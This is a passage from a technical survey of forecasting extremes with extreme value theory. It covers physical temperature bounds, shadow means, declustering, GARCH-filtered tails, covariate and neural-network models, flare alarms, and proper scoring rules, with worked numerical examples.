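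In weather data for land between 40° and 65° north, about 0.9% of summer days exceeded even this limit, or 0.6% with the more exact version. Nicolas and Hotz describe a day near Elko, Nevada, that was about 4°C above the limit. Such days occur in dry regions where the ground heats a shallow layer of air faster than convection can remove the heat. The limit also depends on the temperature several kilometres up, so a forecaster still has to estimate how high that temperature could be.

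Noyelle and colleagues proposed a way to combine physical and statistical limits on temperature in *Integration of physical bound constraints to alleviate shortcomings of statistical models*. In climate simulations, the physical limits were 3 to 8°C higher than those from extreme value models. When the statistical model was given the physical limit, it underestimated extreme temperatures less and fit more ordinary ones no worse.

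A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this is possible. Suppose the average excess over a threshold is 1.2°C and the fitted γ is −0.4. Then σ is 1.68, and no excess can be larger than 4.2°C. If physics allows excesses of up to 9.2°C, a fit with the same average has γ = −0.15 and σ = 1.38. An excess of more than 5°C, impossible under the first fit, now has a probability of about one in 190. A small sample may not be enough to distinguish the two fits.

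The result depends on the physical limit the forecaster adopts, which is uncertain. Leterrier (2025), in *Extreme temperatures*, reported that no observations exceeded a limit of this type and that the fit remained reasonable, but left accounting for the limit's uncertainty to future work.

### When the forecast has no finite mean

If the tail is so heavy that γ is 1 or more, the fitted distribution has an infinite mean, even when the quantity has an upper limit. Deaths in a war cannot exceed the number of people alive, and an insurer's loss cannot exceed the total sum insured.

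Estimates of γ near 1 can arise in practice. Pacifici and colleagues report that the worst 5% of European climate disasters since 1980 caused 64% of the total losses. If all losses followed a Pareto distribution, that share would imply a γ of about 0.85. With 100 exceedances, the maximum likelihood estimate would have a standard error of 0.19, so the data could not rule out an infinite mean.

In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb proposed a remedy for a quantity Y that lies between t and a known maximum M.

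1. Replace each observation Y by Z = t − M log((M − Y)/(M − t)). This stretches the scale so that Z has no upper limit.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the large values of Z.
3. Convert the fitted distribution back to the original scale and calculate its mean, which is always finite.

They call the result the shadow mean because it is not immediately visible in the data. The transformation hardly changes values far below the maximum. If t is negligible and Y is 1% of M, for example, Z is only 0.5% larger than Y. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that, unlike cutting off the distribution at M, the transformation is smooth, so extreme value theory still applies to Z.

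With t = 10, M = 10,000, γ = 1 and σ = 10, the fitted distribution of Z has an infinite mean, but the shadow mean of Y is 73. Raising the maximum M tenfold, to 100,000, increases the shadow mean by only about a third, to 96. The shadow mean therefore depends, though not strongly, on a maximum far above every observation.

The error in γ matters more. The method guarantees a finite shadow mean, but this error can make it imprecise. With 100 exceedances, the standard error of γ is 0.2. Raising γ by that amount, from 1 to 1.2, with σ unchanged, increases the shadow mean from 73 to 111.

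*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) defends infinite-mean models, which Cirillo and Taleb try to avoid. It accepts that real risks are eventually bounded, but argues that the models are not pathological and are particularly useful for catastrophic and operational risks. It also warns that several common methods in statistics and risk management do not work for these models.

Whether to include a maximum depends on what the forecast is for. An insurer who needs an average loss has to introduce one, and Cirillo and Taleb's method does so explicitly. A planner who needs a quantile can usually ignore the maximum. In the example, the 95th percentile is 200 without a maximum and 198 with M = 10,000. Quantiles are therefore a safer summary than the mean when γ is close to 1.

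### Working limits on extrapolation

Conformal prediction gives the clearest limit for forecasters who want to assume nothing about the tail. It measures forecast errors on a separate calibration sample and uses their ranks to set the width of future intervals. If the next error is equally likely to take any rank, it exceeds all n earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1), so a sample of 999 errors can support a 99.9% interval. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that the classical method cannot guarantee a finite interval at higher levels, because that would require extrapolation.

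*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest errors and uses a confidence interval for the required quantile to set the prediction interval. The prediction interval has the right coverage if the confidence interval does. Beyond the calibration data, this guarantee depends on how accurate the fitted tail is.

In *An Intuitive Curve-Fit Approach to Probability-Preserving Prediction of Extremes*, McRobie (2014) tested how far forecasters can extrapolate from 20 observations. He drew 10,000 samples from generalised Pareto distributions with many different values of γ and estimated levels with return periods of 21 to 400 observations. As in Jewson and colleagues' tests, plug-in levels were generally too low. When the true γ is zero, for example, about half of the samples give a negative estimate of γ, which imposes an upper limit on the fitted distribution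 and makes the forecast too low.

McRobie corrected this by adding an amount to the estimated γ that grows with the return period. He found the amounts by trial and error. The corrected forecasts were close to their intended return periods, even when these were as long as 400 observations, about 19 times as far as the data reach. They also did well on 15 other types of distribution, using the largest 20 of 200 observations. McRobie still declined to recommend extrapolating so far, and argued only that forecasters who do so should use a method that gets the probabilities right.

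These simulations show that long-range forecasts can be reliable on average, but individual forecasts may still be far off. At a range of about three times the length of the record, with 150 exceedances, the standard error of the extreme threshold is at least as large as the scale of the peaks above it. With 20 exceedances, the same formula gives standard errors 2.7 times as large. Three record lengths is therefore a reasonable limit for relying on a single fitted curve when there are about 150 exceedances, and the limit should be lower when there are fewer.

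Restricting forecasts to short return periods does not protect against a wrong model. The Pacific Northwest forecast failed in the first year after a 71-year record, so this restriction would not have helped. Data from neighbouring stations or a physical bound on temperature might have helped, because either would have raised the estimated upper limit before the heatwave.

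## What changes when observations depend on the past or on known conditions?

The forecasts so far treat observations as independent draws from a single distribution. But hot days come in spells, large market losses cluster in crises, and the climate changed between 1991 and 2023. When observations depend on the past, a record holds less evidence about the tail than it would if it had the same number of independent exceedances. Dependence also makes the near future more predictable, because a hot day today makes another one tomorrow more likely.

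### Clusters of exceedances

Hot days come in spells, so the 169 Milan days above 34°C provide less information than 169 independent days would. If every spell lasted three days and its temperature stayed constant, the record would hold only about 56 independent values, and the standard error of γ would be 0.66/√56 = 0.09 instead of 0.05. Temperatures vary within real spells, so the loss of information is probably smaller, but intervals that assume independent days are still likely to be too narrow.

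The usual measure of clustering is the extremal index θ, which is 1 divided by the average number of exceedances in a cluster at very high thresholds. It equals 1 for independent observations. As *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) explains, k exceedances form about kθ independent clusters.

Declustering keeps only the largest value of each cluster. Suppose a summer has six days above 34°C:

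| Day of the summer | 20 | 21 | 23 | 31 | 32 | 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 34.6 | 35.8 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 34.3 |

A common rule puts two exceedances in the same cluster if fewer than l consecutive days below the threshold separate them. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (2026) uses l = 3. Here, l = 3 gives three clusters, with maxima of 35.8, 36.4 and 34.3°C, and an estimated θ of 3/6 = 0.5. The forecaster then fits the generalised Pareto distribution to the three maxima.

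The answer depends on l. With l = 1 there are four clusters and θ is 0.67, and with l = 8 there are two and θ is 0.33. Ferro and Segers avoided this choice by using the gaps between exceedances. Belzile and Davison describe their result: at a high threshold, a gap is close to zero with probability 1 − θ, because the next exceedance belongs to the same cluster, and otherwise follows an exponential distribution. Matching the mean and mean square of this mixture gives

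θ = 2 × (average gap)² / (average squared gap)

The gaps in the example are 1, 2, 8, 1 and 50 days, so θ = 2 × 12.4²/514 = 0.60. Declustering still needs a rule for where clusters end, but an estimate of θ indicates how many clusters to expect.

Clustering does not change the distribution the forecaster is estimating. *Limitations of the Generalized Pareto Distribution-based estimators for the local dimension* (2024) points out that shuffling a series leaves its exceedances the same, so the limiting distribution of the excesses cannot depend on θ. The excesses of cluster maxima have the same limiting distribution. Clusters pass a high level about θ times as often as single observations do, and this factor cancels in the ratio of the rates for two such levels. A forecaster can therefore either decluster or keep all the exceedances and widen the intervals to allow for dependence.

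Dependence changes the chance that a period has no extreme event. The probability that none of m observations exceeds x is about F(x)^(mθ), compared with F(x)^m for independent observations. For the 100-year level of a daily series, θ = 0.5 lowers the chance of at least one exceedance in a century from 63% to 39%. The expected number of exceedances is one in both cases, but with clustering more centuries have none and the others tend to have several.

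*Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) reports that declustered extremes in climate data often have an extremal index close to 1, so declustering works there. Market volatility can stay high for months, which makes it harder to tell where one cluster ends and the next begins. Declustering also discards information about whether the market is calm or turbulent today, which is what a bank most needs for tomorrow's forecast.

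### Filtering out volatility

McNeil and Frey's method for financial series keeps that information. It treats the loss on day i as

Y_i = m_i + s_i × ε_i

where m_i is the expected loss and s_i the volatility, both of which depend on earlier days, and the shocks ε_i are independent with the same distribution. The standard volatility model, GARCH(1,1), sets s_i² to a constant plus a multiple of the previous day's squared surprise plus a multiple of the previous day's s². A large surprise therefore raises the volatility, which then declines gradually.

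1. Fit the volatility model and estimate m_i and s_i for each day.
2. Calculate the residuals (Y_i − m_i)/s_i, which should be roughly independent.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the k largest residuals.
4. Forecast m and s for tomorrow, multiply the residual forecast by s and add m.

Suppose 10% of residuals exceed 1.3, with γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.6. The level that one residual in 1,000 exceeds is then 1.3 + 0.6 × (100^0.2 − 1)/0.2 = 5.8. If the expected loss is zero, the corresponding market loss is 2.9% on a calm day with a volatility of 0.5%, and 17.5% on a turbulent day with a volatility of 3%. The tail index is the same on both days, and only the scale changes.

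Padoan and Rizzelli prove that their results on predictive densities, interval coverage and tail equivalence also hold for this method if the estimates of m and s are accurate enough. In the example, the scale of residuals above 5.8 is 1.5, so even a 10% error in tomorrow's volatility moves the extreme threshold by 0.39 of that scale, in addition to the error in the tail fit.

The theory covers only one-step-ahead forecasts for series that a model of this form describes. Padoan and Rizzelli do not extend it to other kinds of serial dependence, because the behaviour of the generalised Pareto likelihood is not yet known for them.

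### The Dow Jones study

Padoan and Rizzelli applied the method to 8,785 daily losses of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, from January 1985 to December 2019. They measured each loss as the fall in the logarithm of the index. For the raw losses, estimates of γ were stable at about 0.35 when k was between 100 and 350.

They then fitted GARCH(1,1) models to windows of 1,000 days and used the k = 100 largest residuals in each window to forecast the 99.9% quantile of the next day's loss. They also calculated 99% prediction intervals for losses beyond that level. (The printed formula starts the windows 1,000 days apart, which would give only eight forecasts. Since the paper describes the windows as rolling and the forecasts as following bursts of volatility, the windows probably moved forward one day at a time.)

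The residuals from the last window, December 2015 to December 2019, had an estimated γ of about 1, which is too high. Raw losses combine the shocks with changing volatility, which can make the tail heavier but not lighter, so the residuals should have a tail no heavier than that of the raw losses, with a γ of at most about 0.35. A value of 1 also contradicts the usual GARCH assumption that shocks have unit variance, which requires a γ below 1/2.

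The estimate came from Hill's method, which is biased upwards at such a low threshold. For a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose true γ is 0.25, Hill's estimate from the top 10% of the data averages about 0.41. This kind of bias explains part of the gap, but probably not all.

If γ were 1, the 99.9% quantile of the residuals would be 100 times their 90% quantile. On a day with a volatility of 1%, the Dow would have a one in 1,000 chance of falling by roughly 70% or more. The published forecasts probably did not use this value, because they came from maximum likelihood, probability-weighted moments and Bayesian fits. Padoan and Rizzelli found that maximum likelihood gave very similar forecasts to probability-weighted moments, which cannot produce an estimate as high as γ = 1 with the pairwise weights.

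The forecasts were judged by eye, and the intervals were considered well calibrated because they contained all the observed peaks. One forecast a day would give 7,785 forecasts, and losses should exceed the 99.9% level on about eight of those days. Intervals that covered only 90% of such losses would still contain all eight 43% of the time. Counting how often losses exceeded the forecast level would have been a simple first check, and formal tests of tail calibration also exist.

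### Letting the tail depend on known conditions

Past losses are one kind of useful information. Others are the season, the weather pattern or the global mean temperature, which statisticians call covariates. The most direct way to use a covariate x is to let the threshold and both parameters depend on it:

P(Y > y, given x) = (1 − τ₀) × (1 + γ(x)(y − u(x))/σ(x))^(−1/γ(x))

Here u(x) is a high quantile under conditions x, and 1 − τ₀ is the probability of exceeding it. A simple version sets log σ(x) = a + bx, which keeps the scale positive. It holds γ constant because the data rarely show how γ changes with x. Maximum likelihood then estimates a, b and γ together.

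The first step is to set the threshold, usually by quantile regression, which fits a curve that the same chosen share of observations exceed whatever the conditions. The second step, estimating γ and σ from the excesses, can be unstable because the errors in the two are negatively correlated. A common remedy is to model ν = σ(1 + γ) instead of σ. The errors in ν and γ are uncorrelated in large samples, which follows from Smith's covariance matrix.

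The proportional-tail model is more restrictive. Dombry and colleagues assume that, at high levels,

P(Y > y, given x) ≈ c(x) × P(Y > y)

Conditions x multiply the probability of an extreme event by the scedasis function c(x) and leave γ unchanged. The return-level formula still applies, with the share of exceedances k/n multiplied by c(x). In the earlier example with 150 exceedances of 10 among 3,000 observations, σ = 4 and γ = 0.25, one observation in 1,000 exceeds 36.5. This level rises to 44.6 when c = 2 and falls to 29.8 when c = 0.5.

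The model's main advantage is that all the exceedances contribute to the estimates of γ and σ. The forecaster estimates c(x) by dividing the share of exceedances that occurred under conditions close to x by the share of all observations that did. If a fifth of the exceedances but only a tenth of the observations occurred under those conditions, the estimate is 2. Dombry and colleagues give a Bayesian version and prove that its credible intervals have the right coverage in large samples. The estimate of c is still rough in practice. With 3,000 observations and 150 exceedances, the 300 observations closest to x would contain about 15 exceedances if c = 1, so the standard error of c would be about 0.26.

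Pacifici and colleagues applied this model, with time as the covariate, to European losses from climate disasters. They forecast an average extreme loss of about €27 billion in 2024 (95% interval €3.7 to 33 billion) and €30 billion in 2025 (95% interval €4 to 34 billion). These intervals differ little from their stationary forecast of €5 to 37 billion.

The effect of time in these data can reflect more than changes in climate. The yearly number of extreme losses was fairly stable, but the number of recorded smaller losses grew, which Pacifici and colleagues attribute partly to better reporting. Since c compares extreme losses with all recorded losses, better reporting of small losses lowers c even if disasters become no rarer.

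### Trees and neural networks

Linear formulas become inadequate when many covariates interact, so recent methods use decision trees or neural networks to estimate how the parameters depend on x. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) notes that these methods still rely on the generalised Pareto distribution to extrapolate. The form of that distribution comes from the limit theorem.

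Pasche and Engelke's extreme quantile regression neural network, for example, takes the covariates as inputs and outputs ν(x) and γ(x). Training maximises the generalised Pareto likelihood of the exceedances. Pasche and Engelke used a time-series version, which also takes the recent past into account, to forecast floods in Switzerland one day ahead.

*A simulation study comparing statistical approaches for estimating extreme quantile regression* (El Bernoussi and El Arrouchi, 2025) compared this network with a model by Carvalho and colleagues in which the maxima of the response depend on the maxima of the covariates. On simulated series with 7,000 training observations, the network predicted quantiles more accurately. El Bernoussi and El Arrouchi then forecast fires in the Fez-Meknes region of Morocco from maximum temperatures at five stations. The comparison did not include a simple regression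 on σ and γ, so it does not show that a neural network is necessary.

*Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to fit a generalised extreme value distribution to block maxima. The method performed well in simulations against two earlier learning methods for quantile regression. One of those, Meinshausen's quantile forest, only reweights past observations, so it cannot forecast a value above the highest one observed. Any advantage over the quantile forest may therefore come partly from extreme value theory rather than from the new forest.

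Flexible methods need many exceedances. If a network is trained on only 150, there is little data for any particular combination of conditions. El Bernoussi and El Arrouchi also note that bootstrap confidence intervals are not well understood for such models. The threshold cannot be tuned in the usual way, by comparing training losses, because different thresholds leave different sets of exceedances.

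### Trends and the meaning of a return level

Climate change makes time, or global mean temperature, a covariate in most environmental records. The Milan fit shows how much a small trend can matter. The results below use its rounded maximum likelihood estimates and assume that every summer day becomes 1°C warmer and nothing else changes.

| | 1991–2023 fit | 1°C warmer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
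| Chance that a summer day exceeds 36°C | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.4 |
| Chance that a summer day exceeds 38°C | 0.032% | 0.32% | 9.8 |
| Upper limit | 38.8°C | 39.8°C | – |

A temperature of 38°C goes from occurring once in about 25 summers to once in fewer than three. The ratio of the new probability to the old increases with the level, and above 38.8°C it is infinite, because days that were impossible become possible. The proportional-tail model cannot describe this change, since it multiplies the probabilities of all high levels by the same factor and keeps the same upper limit. It suits conditions that make extremes more frequent without changing their size. A model that shifts the whole distribution, like the one Philip and colleagues fitted to the Pacific Northwest temperatures, is more plausible for a warming climate.

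A trend can also distort measures of clustering. With a fixed threshold, most exceedances in a warming record fall in the later years, which looks like clustering even if the days are otherwise independent. *A novel statistical workflow for nonstationary modelling of successive Fréchet extremes* (2025) therefore estimates the extremal index with a threshold that follows a moving 95% or 99% quantile.

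A trend also makes return levels ambiguous. The level that observations have a 1% chance of exceeding in a given year is no longer the level they exceed on average once in a century. The 1% level changes from year to year, so anyone quoting it has to name the year.

Engineers usually care about the risk over a structure's whole life. Suppose floods have a 1% chance of overtopping a new wall in its first year, and that this chance grows by 3% a year, to 1.03% in the second year and 4.3% in the fiftieth. The probability of at least one such flood in 50 years is 68%, compared with 39% if the chance stayed at 1%. Rootzén and Katz proposed basing designs on this kind of probability. Their "design life level" is the level that has a stated chance of being exceeded during a stated period, such as 5% between 2030 and 2080.

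Applying this definition requires a forecast of the covariate. Regressing on time means assuming that the past trend will continue for another 50 years. Using global mean temperature instead lets the forecaster compare emission scenarios, but the result depends on the scenario and on whether local extremes keep responding to global warming as they have so far. Padoan and Rizzelli hope to use climate or weather simulations as covariates in future work.

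### When to raise an alarm

Sometimes a forecaster only has to decide whether to warn of an extreme event. Bobbia and Stoev (2026), in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events*, study alarms that sound when a function h of the covariates X exceeds a threshold. They measure an alarm's quality by its precision, the probability that the event happens given that the alarm sounds. A forecaster could increase precision by warning only in the most obvious cases, so alarms can be compared fairly only if they sound equally often. Bobbia and Stoev mostly consider alarms that are as frequent as the events.

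In principle, the best alarm ranks conditions by the ratio of how often they occur before events to how often they occur at other times, and sounds for those with the highest ratios. But very rare events provide too few examples to estimate these ratios well.

As the event becomes rarer, the precision approaches the tail-dependence coefficient of Y and h(X), which is the limiting probability that Y is extreme given that h(X) is equally extreme. In the limit, no alarm's precision can exceed the largest coefficient that any h achieves.

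The coefficient can be zero even when the covariates predict ordinary values well. If Y and h(X) are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the best alarm has a precision of 38% for events with a probability of 1 in 100, and 19% for events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Bobbia and Stoev show that the precision tends to zero as events become rarer whenever the dependence is of this normal type, unless the covariates determine Y exactly.

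Heavy-tailed variables that become extreme together allow better alarms. For these, Bobbia and Stoev look for the best h among functions that double when all the covariates double. They describe each observation by its total size Y + |X|, the share U = Y/(Y + |X|) that belongs to the response, and the direction Θ = X/|X|, which records the relative sizes of the covariates. When the total size is very large, U and Θ settle into a limiting distribution, and the precision becomes

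E[min(U, (1 − U)h(Θ))] / E[U]

The requirement that alarms be as frequent as events becomes E[(1 − U)h(Θ)] = E[U], which acts as a fixed budget of alarms to divide among the directions. Increasing h in one direction uses up some of the budget, but improves precision only in cases where U is still larger than (1 − U)h. The best division makes the gain per unit of budget the same in every direction, since otherwise moving some of the budget would help. This leads to the solution

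h(x) = |x| × q(θ)/(1 − q(θ)), with θ = x/|x|

where q(θ) is a quantile of U among observations with direction θ, after weighting each one by 1 − U. The quantile level α is the same for all directions, and the forecaster adjusts it until alarms are as frequent as events.

Because α is an ordinary level rather than an extreme one, the forecaster can estimate q(θ) from the observations with the largest total size, using standard software for methods such as quantile forests. Bobbia and Stoev prove that, under mild conditions, the precision of the estimated alarm approaches the best possible within this class.

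Restricting alarms to functions that double when the covariates double can reduce their precision. Bobbia and Stoev construct an example in which two covariates determine Y exactly, so a perfect alarm exists, but the precision of alarms in the restricted class can be made arbitrarily low. By contrast, if Y and the covariates are sums of the same independent heavy-tailed factors, an extreme observation is nearly always due to a single factor, which can be identified from the direction of X. The precision then approaches 100%, as long as no two factors affect the covariates in the same proportions.

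Bobbia and Stoev tested their method on solar flares, bursts of radiation from the Sun that can disrupt satellites and power supplies. They aimed to predict whether the daily maximum X-ray flux would reach M class (10⁻⁵ watts per square metre) or the rarer X class (10⁻⁴). The covariates were the previous day's flux and five measurements of the active regions on the Sun's surface. They trained the method on 1,941 days from 2010 to 2017 and tested it on 2,018 days from 2017 to 2025. The quantile forest used only the top 3% of training days by total size, about 58 days.

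They report the true skill statistic, which is the share of flare days that had an alarm minus the share of days without flares that had one.

| Flare class | Best score | Alarm rate at that score | Existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.66 | about 30% | 0.7, sometimes 0.8 |
| X | 0.64 | about 40% | barely 0.5 in operational use |

The X-class result is better than the existing methods, with hardly any tuning, but the alarm sounded on two days in five. A score of 0.64 at that alarm rate means that nearly every flare day had an alarm, as did roughly a third of the other days. If 3% of days had X-class flares, for example, at most 7.5% of the alarms would be correct. Bobbia and Stoev themselves warn that a high score can go with poor precision, and that an alarm as frequent as the flares may score much lower. (The formula they print for precision, correct alarms divided by all flares,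 is in fact the share of flares detected.)

The scores in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because they are the highest over all alarm rates on the test data, and a forecaster would have to choose the rate in advance. That choice depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed flare, which the skill statistic does not take into account.

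## How should forecasts of rare events be scored?

After a disaster, people tend to judge forecasters by whether they predicted it. This rewards forecasters who predict disaster all the time. Statisticians avoid the problem by scoring every forecast, including those for uneventful days, with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule assigns a penalty that forecasters cannot expect to reduce by exaggerating. Some proper scores emphasise high levels, but none can reliably show whether a forecast has the right tail index.

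### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a town has 1,000 quiet days, each with a 1% chance of flooding, and 20 stormy days, each with a 50% chance. Ten floods occur on quiet days and ten on stormy days. Anna knows each day's chance of flooding and reports it as her forecast. Boris forecasts a flood with 100% probability every day. The Brier score penalises each forecast by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if there is a flood and 0 otherwise.

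| Average penalty | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,020 days | 0.015 | 0.98 |
| The 20 flood days only | 0.62 | 0 |

Boris's forecasts are useless overall, but they are perfect on the days that make the news. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and gave the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

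The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. If Anna could foresee every flood, she would also score perfectly on flood days, and Boris would gain nothing by exaggerating.

Other ways of selecting which days or hours to score can also encourage manipulation. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two systems' forecasts of mean hourly rainfall. If the agency assesses only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, a system scores best on average by forecasting the average rainfall of such hours, even when a dry hour is likely. If the agency assesses only hours for which system A forecasts at least 20 mm, system A can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

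### Proper scores, and how weighting can spoil them

A scoring rule S(F, y) gives a penalty to the forecast distribution F when the outcome is y. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. (Some authors reverse the sign, so that higher scores are better.)

An obvious way to emphasise extremes is to multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that is larger for extreme outcomes. This makes it improper. If the forecaster believes that the outcome has density g, the expected penalty is

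∫ w(y) S(F, y) g(y) dy

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected unweighted penalty of someone who believes the density is proportional to w(y)g(y). Since S is proper, the best report is that density and not g. For example, if a forecaster believes that a flood has a 5% chance and flood days count ten times as much as others, the best report is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. If only flood days count, the best report is 100%, which is Boris's forecast.

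The two most common proper scores for a continuous quantity are the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is the predictive density and y is the value that occurred, so it depends only on the density at that value.

The CRPS uses the whole distribution function:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most z, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all levels z. The CRPS has the same units as the observations and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number.

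Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, derived the CRPS of a generalised Pareto forecast. For an observed excess y, let S = (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ) be the forecast probability of a larger one. Their formula then simplifies to

CRPS = y − 2σ(1 − S^(1−γ))/(1 − γ) + σ/(2 − γ)

When γ = 0, S is exp(−y/σ). *Distributional regression and its evaluation with the CRPS* (2022) gives the formula for γ < 1, when the forecast has a finite mean. It also gives the average penalty for a forecast that is exactly right, which is σ/[(2 − γ)(1 − γ)].

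The two scores can differ greatly for the same extreme event. Suppose Milan has a day of 39°C. The maximum likelihood fit ruled this out, but the fit by probability-weighted moments gave it a chance of about one in 4,000 among days above 34°C.

| Penalty for a day of 39°C | Maximum likelihood | Probability-weighted moments |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | infinite | 6.4 |
| CRPS | 3.24°C | 3.23°C |

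Suppose two forecasts put nearly all their probability several degrees below the temperature that occurs, but one gives that temperature a small probability density and the other gives it zero. The logarithmic score gives the second forecast an infinite penalty, which good scores on other forecasts can't offset. The CRPS hardly distinguishes between the two, because it depends on how far the probability lies from the outcome, and that is nearly the same for both.

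### Emphasising the tail without losing propriety

The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight inside the integral:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight now depends on the level z and not on the outcome y. The Brier score is proper at each level, so the total with these weights is proper too. The simplest choice is w(z) = 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it.

For a forecast with a generalised Pareto tail above r, the integral has a simple form. Let p be the forecast probability of exceeding r. If the observation does not exceed r, the penalty is

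p²σ/(2 − γ)

If it exceeds r by y, the penalty is

y − 2pσ(1 − S^(1−γ))/(1 − γ) + p²σ/(2 − γ)

Setting p = 1 recovers the ordinary CRPS of the excess.

The censored likelihood score applies the same idea to the logarithmic score. The penalty is −log F(r) if the observation y is at most r, and −log f(y) if it is higher. All observations up to r therefore receive the same penalty, which depends on how much probability the forecast gave to that region. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, contrasts this with the conditional likelihood score, which measures only the forecast distribution conditional on exceeding r, and not the forecast probability of exceeding it.

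In the running example, 5% of observations exceed 10, and the excesses have γ = 0.25 and σ = 4. Suppose an honest forecaster reports these values, and an alarmist reports the same distribution of excesses but a 50% chance of exceeding 10.

| Observation | Threshold-weighted CRPS: honest | Alarmist | Censored likelihood: honest | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 9.60 | 6.48 | 6.81 | 4.51 |
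| Long-run average | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The alarmist still does better when the observation is 20, but is penalised on each of the 95% of days when nothing happens, and these penalties outweigh the gains.

Lerch and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. Each outcome came from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that changed from case to case, so that outcomes overall followed a standard normal distribution. One forecaster knew the current mean, another always issued the standard normal distribution, and an "extremist" knew the mean but added 2.5 to it. Outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%, counted as extreme.

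| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, extreme cases only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the mean | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Standard normal | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores best only when the comparison leaves out ordinary cases. However, the two honest forecasters get nearly the same threshold-weighted score, although one knows much more than the other.

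### Do weighted scores help to find the better forecast?

A weighted score ignores most of the data, so it may need a larger sample to detect a difference between forecasts. Lerch and colleagues tested this by comparing a standard normal forecast, which was correct, with a Student t distribution that had the same mean and variance but heavier tails. They used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. For thresholds far out in the tail, the test was much more likely to identify the correct forecast with the ordinary logarithmic score than with any of the weighted scores.

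The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests, explains this. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods on all the data, which is the same as comparing their total logarithmic scores.

In practice, both forecasts are usually wrong, and one may be better for ordinary values while the other is better for extremes. A weighted score can then detect a difference that matters to the user. For example, *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of temperature forecasts by meteorologists and an automated system. The ordinary mean squared error showed no significant difference, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists predicted extremes better.

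Detecting an error in the tail index takes a great deal of data, even with the best weighted score. In the running example, suppose a second forecaster gets the 5% right but uses the earlier alternative of γ = 0.35 and σ = 3.68, about one standard error away. The expected difference in score between this forecast and the correct one reaches two standard errors only after roughly 90,000 independent days (nearly 250 years) under the threshold-weighted CRPS, and about 50,000 days under the censored likelihood score. Yet the two forecasts differ greatly for peaks above the one-in-1,000 level.

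*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) recommends that the user of the forecasts, not the forecaster, choose the weight. It also suggests avoiding very high thresholds, or adding the unweighted CRPS so that ordinary observations still count.

### Scores for quantiles and expected shortfall

Some forecasters report a single number, such as the 99.9% quantile, instead of a distribution. A score is consistent for a quantity if reporting its true value minimises the expected penalty. Taggart gives the usual score for the α-quantile when the forecast is x and the outcome is y:

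(1 − α)(x − y) if y < x, and α(y − x) otherwise

Raising the forecast x by one unit increases the loss by 1 − α when the outcome is lower and reduces it by α when the outcome is higher. The expected loss is smallest when the outcome is below x with probability α, so the best forecast is the α-quantile. For the 99.9% quantile, each unit of error adds 999 times as much loss when the forecast is too low as when it is too high.

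Taggart also shows how to emphasise extremes in scores for single-number forecasts. With a threshold of 20 mm, for example, one such score for forecasts of the mean is zero when the forecast and outcome are both below 20 mm, and equals the squared error when both are above. It remains consistent for the mean, so it solves the weather agency's problem.

Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a quantile, has no consistent score of its own. For example, the average loss over the worst half of outcomes is 10 for an investment that always loses 10, and also 10 for one that loses 20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. If a coin toss decides between the two investments, the average over the worst half is 12.5. But a score that made 10 the best report for each investment separately would also make 10 the best report for the coin toss, because the expected penalty for any report would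 be the average of its expected penalties under the two investments.

The remedy is to score expected shortfall together with the quantile, or value at risk. Brehmer and Strokorb credit Fissler and Ziegel with proving in 2016 that this is possible. If the expected shortfall is positive, one suitable score for a forecast quantile v and expected shortfall s is

log s + [v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α)]/s

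For any s, the expected value of the term in square brackets is lowest when v is the true quantile, and this minimum is the true expected shortfall. If we call the minimum m, the remaining expression, log s + m/s, is lowest at s = m.

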